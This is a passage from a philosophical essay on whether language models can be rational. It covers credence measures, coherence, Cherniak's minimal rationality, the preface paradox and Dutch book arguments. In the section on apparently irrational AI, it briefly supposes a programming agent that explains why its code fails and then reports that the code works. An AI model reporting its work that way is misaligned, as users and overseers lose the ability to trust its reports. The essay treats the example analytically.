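Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take the opposite side. They discuss a thought experiment in which a clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts to reply in their place. Its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing to it, because it has only dealt with signals. But if the castaways rewarded the octopus whenever its replies led them to real coconuts, its inner states would survive or disappear depending on where the coconuts are. Human ratings connect a model to the world in a similar way, though loosely. The connection is tighter when developers reward a model for writing programs that run correctly, because the reward then depends on whether the program works rather than on a rater's opinion, which may be mistaken.

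The sharp line between pretrained models and other systems is harder to defend. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that a system may have to track the truth in order to achieve some other goal. Human brains are an example. Natural selection favoured them for survival and reproduction, not for truth as such, yet human beliefs are defective when false. If truth can become a standard for human beliefs because it was useful, it could also become one for a pretrained model if true representations help it predict text. Anyone defending the line would have to explain why usefulness can make truth a standard for humans but not for such a model.

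*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects the appeal to training altogether. On this view, an AI system's function is what people design, deploy or use it to do, and a part's function is what it contributes to that, even if nobody knows how the part works. For example, tiny mineral plates in Roman concrete had the function of preventing cracks in seawater, although the builders did not know about them. By this reasoning, a pretrained model is already held to a standard of truth when a company uses it to answer factual questions, but not when it is used to write fiction.

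This fits our complaints about chatbots well, since a false answer fails the person who asked. But a broken fuel gauge also fails its user, and nobody calls it irrational. When a system is held to a standard of truth, whatever the source of that standard, inconsistency is a malfunction. The malfunction counts as irrationality only if it occurs among states that function as beliefs.

### Inconsistency learned from the text

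A chatbot is first trained to reproduce an inconsistent body of text and then trained to be truthful, which requires consistency. Hofweber and colleagues point out that these tasks can conflict, so a chatbot that contradicts itself may be failing at the second or succeeding at the first. They propose to separate the two by training models from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence the experimenter controls. In their early results, the models' probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the text. They take this as a sign that rational standards have some effect, but it is a weak sign because a model that merely copied its text would show the same pattern.

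An earlier experiment suggests that training on consistent text would not be enough to make a model consistent. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on an artificial language that has 200 names and can express only that one thing comes before or after another. Although the models learned from consistent texts, their degrees of belief were inconsistent.

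In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, the same two researchers trace such failures to the way a model combines the judgements of many authors. Suppose one author ranks three things *a*, *b*, *c*, another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three put *a* before *b*, two put *b* before *c*, and two put *c* before *a*. A model that learns the majority view on each pair ends up with a circular ranking, even though each author's ranking is consistent.

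Betz and Richardson then had their models generate texts that expressed their provisional beliefs, and trained them further on these texts. The models' degrees of belief became more coherent, and when given new information, the models adjusted their other degrees of belief roughly as the rules of probability require. Betz and Richardson conclude that such models can be epistemic agents. By the standard of Hofweber and colleagues, the models are still arational, because they learned only from text that nobody had selected for truth. "Arational" in this sense describes where a system's standards come from, so an arational system can still behave coherently.

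Acquiring a new standard also does not guarantee better performance. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested whether models' answers agreed with what their other answers implied. Mistral models with further training to follow instructions did about as well as those without it. However, that training may not have rewarded truthfulness, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the kind of model the argument concerns.

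### A number for strength of belief

Beliefs come in degrees, and coherence concerns these degrees as well. A model's own probabilities are no help as they stand, because they describe which token comes next and not how likely a claim is to be true. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and looking at the probabilities of its possible replies. Let as(*p*) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed", and let ds(*p*) be the total for replies that dissent. The model's credence in *p* is then

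cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

Suppose we ask the model whether Barcelona is the capital of Spain. It gives a probability of 0.05 to "yes", 0.03 to other ways of agreeing, 0.72 to ways of disagreeing, and 0.20 to replies that avoid the question. Counting only "yes" would give 0.05, which is too low because it leaves out the other ways of agreeing and because some of the probability went to evasions. The formula gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72), or 0.10.

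Suppose we ask whether Barcelona is *not* the capital of Spain, and the model assents with probability 0.66 and dissents with probability 0.22. Its credence in the negation is 0.75. The two credences add up to 0.85 rather than 1, so they break the laws of probability. The definition allows this by design, because we could never detect incoherence with a measure that forced the two numbers to add up to 1. For models with truth as their standard, Hofweber and colleagues hold that credences ought to obey these laws, since credences that break them are less accurate than they could be.

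The formula relies on what a model reveals in its answers, so it fails for a model that lies. Some apparent incoherence may also arise because "no" in English can express agreement with a negative statement. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, as a description of facts about the model. If so, a formula of this kind can give a precise value that misdescribes the model.

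There is already reason to doubt Hofweber and colleagues' prediction that a belief with a credence close to 1 will be hard to give up. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a model's support for each claim from its internal activity and found that claims with similar support could differ systematically in stability. A model may be equally confident that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that a certain river flows through the city, yet give up one belief far more easily than the other.

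### Whether anything counts as a model's evidence

All these standards are synchronic. The usual diachronic standard for credences is the Bayesian one, which says that on learning something new, an agent should adopt the credences it previously held conditional on that information. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this standard does not yet apply to language models. People get evidence by observing the world or learning from others, but it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model, and training it on pictures from comic books would not give it perception. Developers can change a model's beliefs by training it further or editing what it has stored, but such changes come from outside and are not the model's response to a reason. Synchronic standards still apply to the resulting beliefs, so if an edit makes the model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should no longer believe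 that the tower is in France.

This view was reasonable for a bare network, but it fits badly with models that use tools. Suppose a model writes a function and reports that it handles empty lists. It then runs a test, gets an error message in its context window, withdraws the report and rewrites the function. The message depends on what the code does, and its content explains why the model changed its answer, even though the weights stayed the same. The message therefore seems to be evidence. To a model that had only learned to continue text, it might be just more text. But if developers reward a model for code that works, then by Hofweber and colleagues' own reasoning, responding correctly to error messages becomes part of what its inner states are for.

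Other researchers treat a model's context as its evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) judges a change of answer by the support available to the model at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. A reliable document is a better reason to change than a user's bare assertion, even if the document happens to be wrong and the assertion true. *Why ChatGPT Doesn’t Think* argues that ChatGPT is not a thinker because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT responds incorrectly to its evidence. That argument and the view of Hofweber and colleagues cannot both be right, since a system must have evidence to respond to it incorrectly.

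Measurements suggest that models respond to evidence, but unreliably. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to following Bayes' rule, even though they had only been pretrained. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found that models generally became more confident when given true evidence but did not follow Bayesian principles consistently. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that in-context updates generally violate Bayes' rule, but they think that models with suitable tools could already make complex updates in scientific work.

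The line between changes that come from inside a system and changes that come from outside is also not always clear. Smolin and Wilder let models begin reasoning about a problem, split the run into several copies partway through, and compared the copies' beliefs. They found that a model's beliefs shift considerably as it reasons, with no change to its weights. Betz and Richardson set up the training process for their models, but the models generated the texts they trained on. Standards of revision over time therefore seem to apply to some current systems, though only to changes that result from their evidence or reasoning.

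### Coherence among goals

Truth cannot explain why an agent's goals should fit together, because goals are neither true nor false. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, looks for the explanation in what it takes to act. Behaviour-based accounts of agency, such as Dennett's intentional stance, build in coherence because they attribute goals only where these make sense of what a system does. Realist accounts explain agency by inner representations of goals. Each representation can have its content independently of the others, so these accounts do not guarantee that the goals fit together.

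Shea argues that realists should add mechanisms that promote coherence to their accounts. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency in terms of a system's goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on its surroundings, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. It does not list coherence, although long-term planning would be difficult without some of it. However, Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes coherence among its criteria for counting an inner state as a belief, along with accuracy, uniformity and use.

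In Shea's example, a person at a buffet wants food but also wants the good opinion of friends, who will think less of a glutton. We can add numbers by supposing that filling a plate gains two units of food and loses two units of status, while giving the plate away a minute later loses the food and regains one unit of status. If the person at first values food twice as much as status, filling the plate is worth 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. If they then come to value status three times as much as food, giving the plate away is worth 3 × 1 − 2 = 1. Each act is right by the person's values at the time, but together they leave the person with no food and less status than before.

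More skilful calculation at each moment would not help, because neither calculation was wrong. What the person lacks is a stable way of weighing the two goals. No fixed weights recommend both acts, since the first makes sense only if food matters more than status, and the second only if status matters more than twice as much as food. (A change of mind is not always self-defeating in this way. Someone who fills a plate and then learns that a friend has had nothing to eat may have a good reason to give it away.)

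Shea treats coherence and agency as matters of degree. Substantial incoherence is normal in people, and more sophisticated mechanisms for coherence make a system more of an agent along one of several dimensions. A system needs these mechanisms more as its ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex. A thermostat never undermines itself, but only because it has a single goal, so its coherence is little evidence of agency.

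Shea's argument gives some support to the claim that rational agents keep their attitudes coherent, but less to the claim that they do so by revising them. A fixed set of weights prevents the trouble at the buffet without the agent noticing a conflict or changing its mind. Shea allows engineers to achieve coherence through a system's design or its training. A system without mechanisms for coherence would be less of an agent and worse at achieving any of its goals, but there is no point at which it would stop being an agent.

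### When to call odd behaviour irrational

These arguments don't settle how to interpret a particular strange reply. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare this difficulty to one that social scientists have long faced in studying other cultures. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response, and argue that these help us judge when behaviour really is irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better. Suppose an anthropologist hears villagers say that twins are birds. The villagers may be mistaken by their own standards, the remark may make good sense as a statement about twins and the spirits of the sky, or it may be a formula that people recite without asserting anything.

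A language model may put the chance of an event at 60 per cent and then refuse a bet on it at two to one, which looks like a conflict between belief and action. Smolin and Wilder found that the answers of weaker models sometimes reflect one underlying degree of belief, which the models convert into numbers and choices on different scales. In those cases the fault is in the conversion, and the belief may be stable. "Irrational" seems the right word, however, for a programming agent that reads an error message, correctly explains why its code fails, and then reports that the code works, because it has ignored evidence it had just used. When a model answers "yes" in one chat and "no" in another only because of sampling, there is no point in looking for the model's reason.

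The Barcelona case could be either irrational or non-rational. Blaming training that rewarded agreeable replies gives a non-rational explanation. But alcohol can cause a man to draw a foolish conclusion, and we still call the conclusion irrational because he usually responds to reasons. If the model normally changes its answers about capitals when it reads a better source, and gives in only when the conversation turns to friendship, we can fairly call the lapse irrational too. If its answers follow the user's tone on every subject, whatever the sources say, then its training explains them better, and calling the lapse irrational adds nothing to the explanation.

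## Why no finite thinker is fully consistent, and when inconsistency is reasonable

No thinker with limited time and memory can make sure that all its attitudes fit together at every moment. Some people also seem right to have attitudes that don't fit together, such as a careful author who expects to have made a mistake somewhere in a long book. If rationality required complete consistency at every moment, the Barcelona exchange would disqualify the model however well it reasoned about everything else.

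### The cost of checking

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of two, three or four smaller ones. Anyone who believed this along with the ordinary rules of arithmetic had inconsistent beliefs, but nobody found the conflict until 1966, when a computer search by Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin showed that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Everyday beliefs can also conflict without our noticing. To be sure that a set of beliefs is consistent, we have to find a way they could all be true together. The most obvious method is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic claims. Three independent claims give eight lines, and *n* claims give 2ⁿ, so each new claim doubles the length of the table. In *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto calculate that at a millionth of a second per line, a table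 for 100 claims would take more than 40 quadrillion years.

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagines a computer that uses a truth table to test beliefs for consistency, checking each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had run for the whole history of the universe, which he put at 20 billion years, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. A table for 138 independent beliefs has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would not have finished. (With the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, it would already fail at 137.) Cherniak roughly estimates that one human mind holds 2.3 million words, facts, memories and goals.

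A truth table is a crude method. Modern programs skip most of the table and can often handle many thousands of claims, but no known method is quick in every case. Computer scientists call this kind of consistency check *NP-complete*. This means that if someone gives us a combination of trues and falses that makes all the beliefs true, we can check it quickly. It also means that any method that always quickly found such a combination, or showed that there was none, could be turned into a quick method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many timetabling and route-planning problems. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Most experts doubt that such a method exists, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, nobody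 has proved that it doesn't.

Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from premises whose logic depends on words such as "all" and "some". Cherniak points out that the perfect logician in many philosophical theories would therefore have to do something that no computer could do even with unlimited time.

The argument rules out a general method by which a finite thinker with many fallible beliefs could find and remove every conflict among them. Read strictly, the first premise requires such a method, because it requires a rational agent to keep its attitudes coherent by revising them. But the argument does not prove that a finite thinker must be inconsistent. A thinker that believed only truths would need no checking, since true beliefs are always consistent with one another, and one that believed very little would have little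 to check.

### Minimal rationality

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asked how rational a creature has to be to have beliefs and desires at all. He began with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes wants to know where an opponent has hidden a photograph. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to save the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he assumed his opponent wanted to keep the photograph, believed fire would destroy it, and would act accordingly.

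If having beliefs required no rationality, then attributing them would give Holmes no reason to expect one action rather than another. If it required perfect rationality, Holmes could not attribute any beliefs to an opponent who was sometimes forgetful. Cherniak concludes that the requirement must lie in between. An agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would

- make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that seem useful to it, and
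- eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs.

Suppose a woman who lives below a dam believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If she never drew conclusions from beliefs like these, even to save her life, it would be hard to say that she had them. But she would be foolish to delay her escape to check whether they were consistent with everything else she believed. Cherniak argues that it would be irrational for a creature with limited time even to try to be perfectly consistent.

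He therefore separates what an agent must do to have beliefs from what it ought to do. It ought to make every sound inference that is within its powers and seems useful. If it forgets to make one, it is not fully rational, but it still has its beliefs.

Dennett had already objected to standards of this sort by asking what determines where the minimum lies if it is less than perfection. The word "some" is so vague that the condition may seem to exclude nothing. Cherniak replies that vague terms can be useful. We can warn a guest not to sit on an antique chair because it is fragile, without knowing exactly how much weight it would bear. He also thinks that psychology makes the condition more precise by showing which inferences a given kind of creature finds easy and which of its beliefs it brings to mind together. A man may believe that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet, and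 know that he is playing it, but fail to connect the two. This failure is worse if he is thinking of both at the time.

A creature that only ever inferred "*p* and *p*" from *p* would fail the condition, because it would draw no useful conclusions. A creature that acted at random would also fail, because Cherniak adds that an agent must avoid enough of the actions that make no sense given its beliefs. *The Universality of Logic* argues, against Cherniak, that every rational creature must also have certain logical abilities, so no account of its psychology may imply that it lacks them. If rejecting a plain contradiction is one of these abilities, a system that could not do it would not be rational, however well it did everything else.

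Current chatbots appear to pass Cherniak's test, which requires only that a system eliminate some of its inconsistencies. In the experiments by Mizumoto and colleagues, every chatbot gave up one of two opposite answers after learning of the conflict. So if the first premise requires only minimal coherence, the second premise, that the system lacks it, is probably false of current chatbots.

### How inconsistent people are

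Johnson-Laird and colleagues studied how well people detect inconsistency. On their theory, people imagine one situation that fits the first sentence and then check the other sentences against it. In one of their problems, the task is to decide whether three sentences about a chair could all be true: it is unsaleable if and only if it is inelegant; it is inelegant if and only if it is unstable; and it is saleable, stable, or both.

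Most of us first imagine an unsaleable, inelegant and unstable chair. It fits the first two sentences but not the third, so we have to start again with a saleable, elegant and stable one, which fits all three. Participants answered 97 per cent of problems correctly when the first situation they imagined was the right one, but only 39 per cent when they had to look for another.

People reliably get some reasoning problems wrong. Suppose that exactly one of two claims is true: that a tray is portable, or that it is not both beautiful and heavy. Could the tray be portable and not beautiful? It could not, because if it is portable, the other claim must be false, which makes the tray both beautiful and heavy. Most people think it could. Johnson-Laird and colleagues found that participants got 27 per cent of such problems right, compared with 86 per cent of similar problems in which the natural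 answer was correct.

People who misjudge a set of sentences do not necessarily believe them all. More direct evidence of inconsistency comes from the *conjunction fallacy*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. They told students about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Then they asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85 per cent chose the second. That answer breaks the laws of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

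The effect is easy to reproduce, but its size depends on how researchers ask the question. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that the error rate fell from 91 to 22 per cent when he asked how many of a hundred people like Linda fitted each description. In 2010 Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin reported that people made the error less often when a correct answer earned a small payment, and even less often when they could discuss it in twos or threes. Some respondents may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer is not incoherent.

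People's preferences are also inconsistent. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with almost the same average return. For example, one bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the other gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Many students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called *preference reversal*. Of 173 students, 127 (73 per cent) did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who hoped to explain the effect away, repeated the experiment in 1979 with real money. Students who chose the safer bet reversed 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the stakes were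 imaginary.

So a strict condition of coherence would exclude people along with language models. Someone could accept this and hold that there are no rational agents, but then the verdict would not be specific to language models. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, takes the more moderate view that if everyone is irrational by some standard, we need an account on which irrationality comes in degrees, and we may need to ask whether the standard is too harsh.

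### Coherence as an ideal to approach

Defenders of coherence can reply that a standard may be correct even if nobody meets it. No one is perfectly honest, but a person who lies once a year is more honest than one who lies every day. To make the same kind of comparison for coherence, we need to measure how far a set of attitudes falls short of it. Staffel (2015) points out in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* that the usual Bayesian framework only separates credences that obey the laws of probability perfectly from those that do not. It therefore groups a thinker whose credences in rain and no rain add up to 0.99 with one whose credences add up to 0.2.

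In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) proposes measuring how far a thinker's credences are from coherent ones. She argues that even someone who will never be fully coherent should reduce this distance, because with a suitable measure, doing so makes their credences more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be.

For example, the model's credences that Barcelona is and is not the capital of Spain were 0.10 and 0.75, which add up to 0.85 instead of 1. We can measure inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false) and adding the squares. Barcelona is not the capital, so the inaccuracy is 0.10² + 0.25² = 0.0725. If it were the capital, the inaccuracy would be 0.90² + 0.75² = 1.3725. The nearest coherent credences are 0.175 and 0.825. If the model moves only halfway there, to 0.1375 and 0.7875, its inaccuracy falls to about 0.064 in the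 first case and 1.364 in the second. The model is still incoherent, but it is more accurate in both cases.

The direction of the change matters. The model could also become fully coherent by keeping 0.10 and raising the other credence to 0.90. Its inaccuracy would then be 0.02 if Barcelona is not the capital but 1.62 if it is, so this change improves accuracy only if Barcelona is not the capital. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* describes Staffel's result as showing that, for any incoherent credences, *some* nudge towards coherence is guaranteed to make them more accurate and less open to exploitation by bets, though Konek thinks the argument needs a small adjustment. The result gives a thinker a reason to make that kind of nudge, but it does not show that every reduction in incoherence is an improvement.

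Credences that are individually reasonable can also be incoherent together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Staffel in which the evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in some claim, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in its negation. A thinker who picks 0.61 and 0.40 has two permissible credences, but they add up to 1.01 rather than 1. This fault seems trivial, but only a theory that recognizes degrees of incoherence can treat it that way.

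Cherniak doubts that people approach perfect rationality at all. Economists like to compare it with the ideal gas laws, which real gases obey approximately. Cherniak thinks a better comparison is with phlogiston, the substance chemists once wrongly believed burning things gave off, when the best action depends on very hard reasoning, because a person may then be no more likely than chance to choose it. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, answers Cherniak by separating idealisations that merely simplify matters of degree, and that we can reverse, from those that we cannot reverse in this way. A pair of credences that add up to 0.85 fits the first description well. Coherent credences also require certainty about every truth of logic, which does not fit it, because a finite thinker cannot reach that certainty through any series of small corrections.

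### A reasoner that becomes coherent only in the limit

This requirement of certainty leads to strange results. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any claim, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything it follows from, so if φ is true, a coherent thinker must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of Staffel's book, asks whether it is really irrational to have a credence of 0.5 in a mathematical theorem that nobody has proved yet.

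*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners who are uncertain about logic. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.5 means that the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Every day the reasoner posts new prices, while a separate program slowly proves theorems. *Traders* are programs that place orders based on these prices. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time ("quickly" in the sense above) can exploit the market.

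For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears, the trader has risked only what it has paid so far. Once one does, the trader gains 50 cents a day without end, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor. If the reasoner instead corrects its price soon after the proof, the trader wins only a limited amount and the mistake does no lasting harm.

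Traders can also profit from conflicts between prices. Suppose a share in one sentence costs 20 cents and a share in another costs 30, and the program proves that at least one of the two sentences is true. Ten shares of each cost $5 altogether and are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which sentence is true. A reasoner that kept offering these prices would lose without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. The program's price for each sentence converges, because if it kept swinging by a substantial amount forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

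A logical inductor is coherent only in the limit, and it is incoherent at every finite stage. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines each day's prices, which represent the reasoner's credences, as a finite list, with a price of 0 for every sentence not on it. Since there are infinitely many truths of logic, the reasoner always gives a credence of 0 to nearly all of them, where coherence requires 1. It also gives 0 to both a sentence and its negation in many cases.

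Coherence in the limit is a weak achievement by itself, because a reasoner could have it and still be certain both that a program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 until it finished running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor does better, because it learns from experience that such claims exclude each other. Its credences in them come to add up to no more than 1, often long before it can work out which is true.

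They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it is extremely slow and does not decide what to think about. It matters for the question of rational agency because it shows that a precise standard of good reasoning can allow incoherence on every day, provided that no easily found pattern of error lasts forever. This resembles the reading of the first premise on which an agent must tend to correct its contradictions. But the standard is too lenient to judge an actual system, because a reasoner's prices over any finite number of days do not affect whether it qualifies. Watching the Barcelona model for a year, for example, could not establish whether it meets the standard.

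### The preface paradox

Limited computing power is one excuse for inconsistency. In 1965, David Makinson, one of the three theorists the AGM postulates are named after, described a case in which inconsistency is reasonable even without that limit.

A historian has written a book that makes 100 claims. She has checked each carefully and has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.63. In the preface she writes that some errors no doubt remain. She now believes each of the 100 claims and also believes that at least one of them is false. She knows that these 101 beliefs cannot all be true.

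She seems to have no better option. She has excellent evidence for every claim in the book and no idea which one is wrong, so she has no reason to drop any particular claim. If she dropped the belief in the preface instead, she would have to suspend judgement on whether her book contains an error, though she thinks an error more likely than not and knows that nearly all books of this kind contain one. The Barcelona model, by contrast, has good evidence about Spain that shows which of its two statements it should give up.

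The objection that 0.63 is too low for belief does not apply to a longer book. With 500 claims, the probability that all are true is less than 0.01, so the historian should be more confident that the book contains an error than she is of any single claim in it. The assumption that the claims are independent matters more than this objection. If every claim rests on one archive, which is either genuine or forged, the claims may all be true or all be false, and the probability that all are true could be as high as 0.99.

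Her *credences* are coherent, because her 0.37 for all the claims together follows from her 0.99 for each by the laws of probability. A thinker can therefore have coherent degrees of belief and inconsistent beliefs at the same time.

Johnston sees the preface as one of many cases in which reasoning about particular matters conflicts with reasoning about how reliable such reasoning is. For example, when a smoker resolves to quit for the fourth time, her record suggests that she will smoke again, but as the person who decides, she also has some reason to believe that she will not. In other cases, removing an inconsistency would be a waste of effort, as when Johnston picks up conflicting beliefs about welding from a lecture and will never think about welding again.

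The standard objection to tolerating inconsistency is that in classical logic every claim follows from inconsistent premises, so the historian could apparently deduce anything at all. But to do so she would have to combine all 101 beliefs in a single argument, and her confidence that they are all true falls as she adds premises, reaching zero when she adds the last. David Christensen argued in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) that logic governs rational thought in this way, by constraining how confident we may be in some claims given our confidence in others. On his view, logic does not require our full beliefs to be consistent or to include everything that follows from them.

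### Judging beliefs by their accuracy

If consistency is not the right standard for full beliefs, another standard has to explain what is wrong with believing a plain contradiction. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson proposed in 2015 that a set of beliefs is defective if some other set of opinions on the same questions would be at least as accurate in every possible situation and more accurate in some.

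Easwaran also developed a version in which a thinker may suspend judgement. Suppose a true belief earns two points, a false belief loses three, and suspending judgement scores zero. If a model believes both that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that it is not, its total is minus one, whichever belief is true. It would do better to suspend judgement on both, so its beliefs are defective.

No rival set of opinions would never score worse than the historian's and sometimes score better. By her own credences, she can expect her belief in each claim in the book to score 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95 points, and her belief that the book contains an error to score about 0.63 × 2 − 0.37 × 3 = 0.15. Both are above zero, so she expects each belief to score better than suspending judgement would. Such a rival set would have a higher expected score than hers, but her opinions already have the highest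 expected score possible.

The two cases differ partly in how many beliefs are involved. If several beliefs cannot all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. Three inconsistent beliefs, like those about the great cook who overcooked the eggs, therefore cannot all be more than two-thirds likely to be true. If a belief must have a probability above 0.9, an inconsistency can be reasonable only among more than ten beliefs. An inconsistency among a few beliefs is thus always a sign that something has gone wrong, but one among many may be what we should expect of a thinker who has many opinions and knows that some are mistaken. A chatbot that stands by each of its answers but warns users that some are wrong is in the same position as the historian, and it does not need to fix this inconsistency.

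### Keeping consistency or giving up belief

Some philosophers defend consistency by redescribing the case. Hannes Leitgeb suggests that publishing the book commits the historian only to the claim that the vast majority of its statements are true. This is consistent with the preface. It also fits how people treat books, since one wrong date doesn't make a reader feel deceived. It fits less well with the fact that if a colleague asked her about any particular claim in the book, she would say without hesitation that it is true.

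Mark Kaplan worries that if inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable, a common form of criticism would lose its force. Showing that a position's claims lead to a contradiction seems to force whoever holds it to give something up, but that person could then keep every claim. The number of claims needed to derive the contradiction answers much of this worry. If a critic needs only four, at least one of them has a probability of at most 0.75, so anyone who was nearly certain of all four has to think again. But if the derivation needs every claim in a long book, the author can fairly reply that she already knew there was a mistake somewhere.

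Richard Jeffrey preferred to describe thinkers only by their credences, without using full belief. The historian then has a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.63 that there is an error, which removes the paradox because these credences don't conflict. But coherence is a more demanding standard than consistency. It requires certainty about every truth of logic, which people never attain and which even a logical inductor approaches only in the limit.

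## What betting, trading and accuracy arguments prove about incoherence

Anyone who describes thinkers only by their credences has to explain what is wrong with incoherent credences. The best-known answers are that they can lead a person into a guaranteed loss and that they are less accurate than they could be. Similar arguments apply to preferences, and Goldstein uses arguments of this kind to claim that language models can never be ideally rational. Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about the assumptions that connect it to rationality.

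### Bets that lose in any weather

Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. By her credences, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains is worth 60p, and so is a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for £1.20. Exactly one pays, so she gets back £1 and loses 20p whatever the weather. If someone's credences add up to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead. The model with credences of 0.10 and 0.75 that Barcelona is and is not the capital of Spain would sell the pair for 85p and then owe £1.

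Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the Dutch book argument in the 1920s and 1930s. The *Dutch book theorem* is that if the prices at which someone will bet break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. S. Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss at prices that obey those laws. The argument depends on the converse, because incoherence would be no special disadvantage if coherent bettors could also face a guaranteed loss.

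Ann may reply that she never gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also explains that she might profit, because a bookmaker who bought both tickets from her at 60p each would give her a certain gain of 20p. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". To answer this problem, he assumes that people accept bets that look better than fair as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent people can then make certain gains too (someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would buy both tickets at 40p each), but only incoherent people face certain losses.

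The argument also assumes that Ann will buy both tickets because she would buy either one alone. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to make both. Defenders can state the stakes in units of what the person values instead of money, but they must then assume that the value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values.

On a more persuasive reading, which also goes back to Ramsey, the bookmaker only reveals an existing fault. A ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain are together as good as a pound coin. Ann values the coin at £1 and the two tickets at £1.20, so she puts two prices on the same thing. This would be a fault even if nobody ever offered her a bet, provided she uses her credences to value her options.

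However, not every incoherent credence involves putting two prices on the same bet. Someone who paid 90p in 1960 for a ticket on Euler's conjecture about fifth powers was certain to lose, because the conjecture is false. But she put only one price on it, and that price may have been sensible given what mathematicians knew at the time. Her certain loss reflects ignorance of mathematics, which is not obviously a form of irrationality.

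### Accuracy without money

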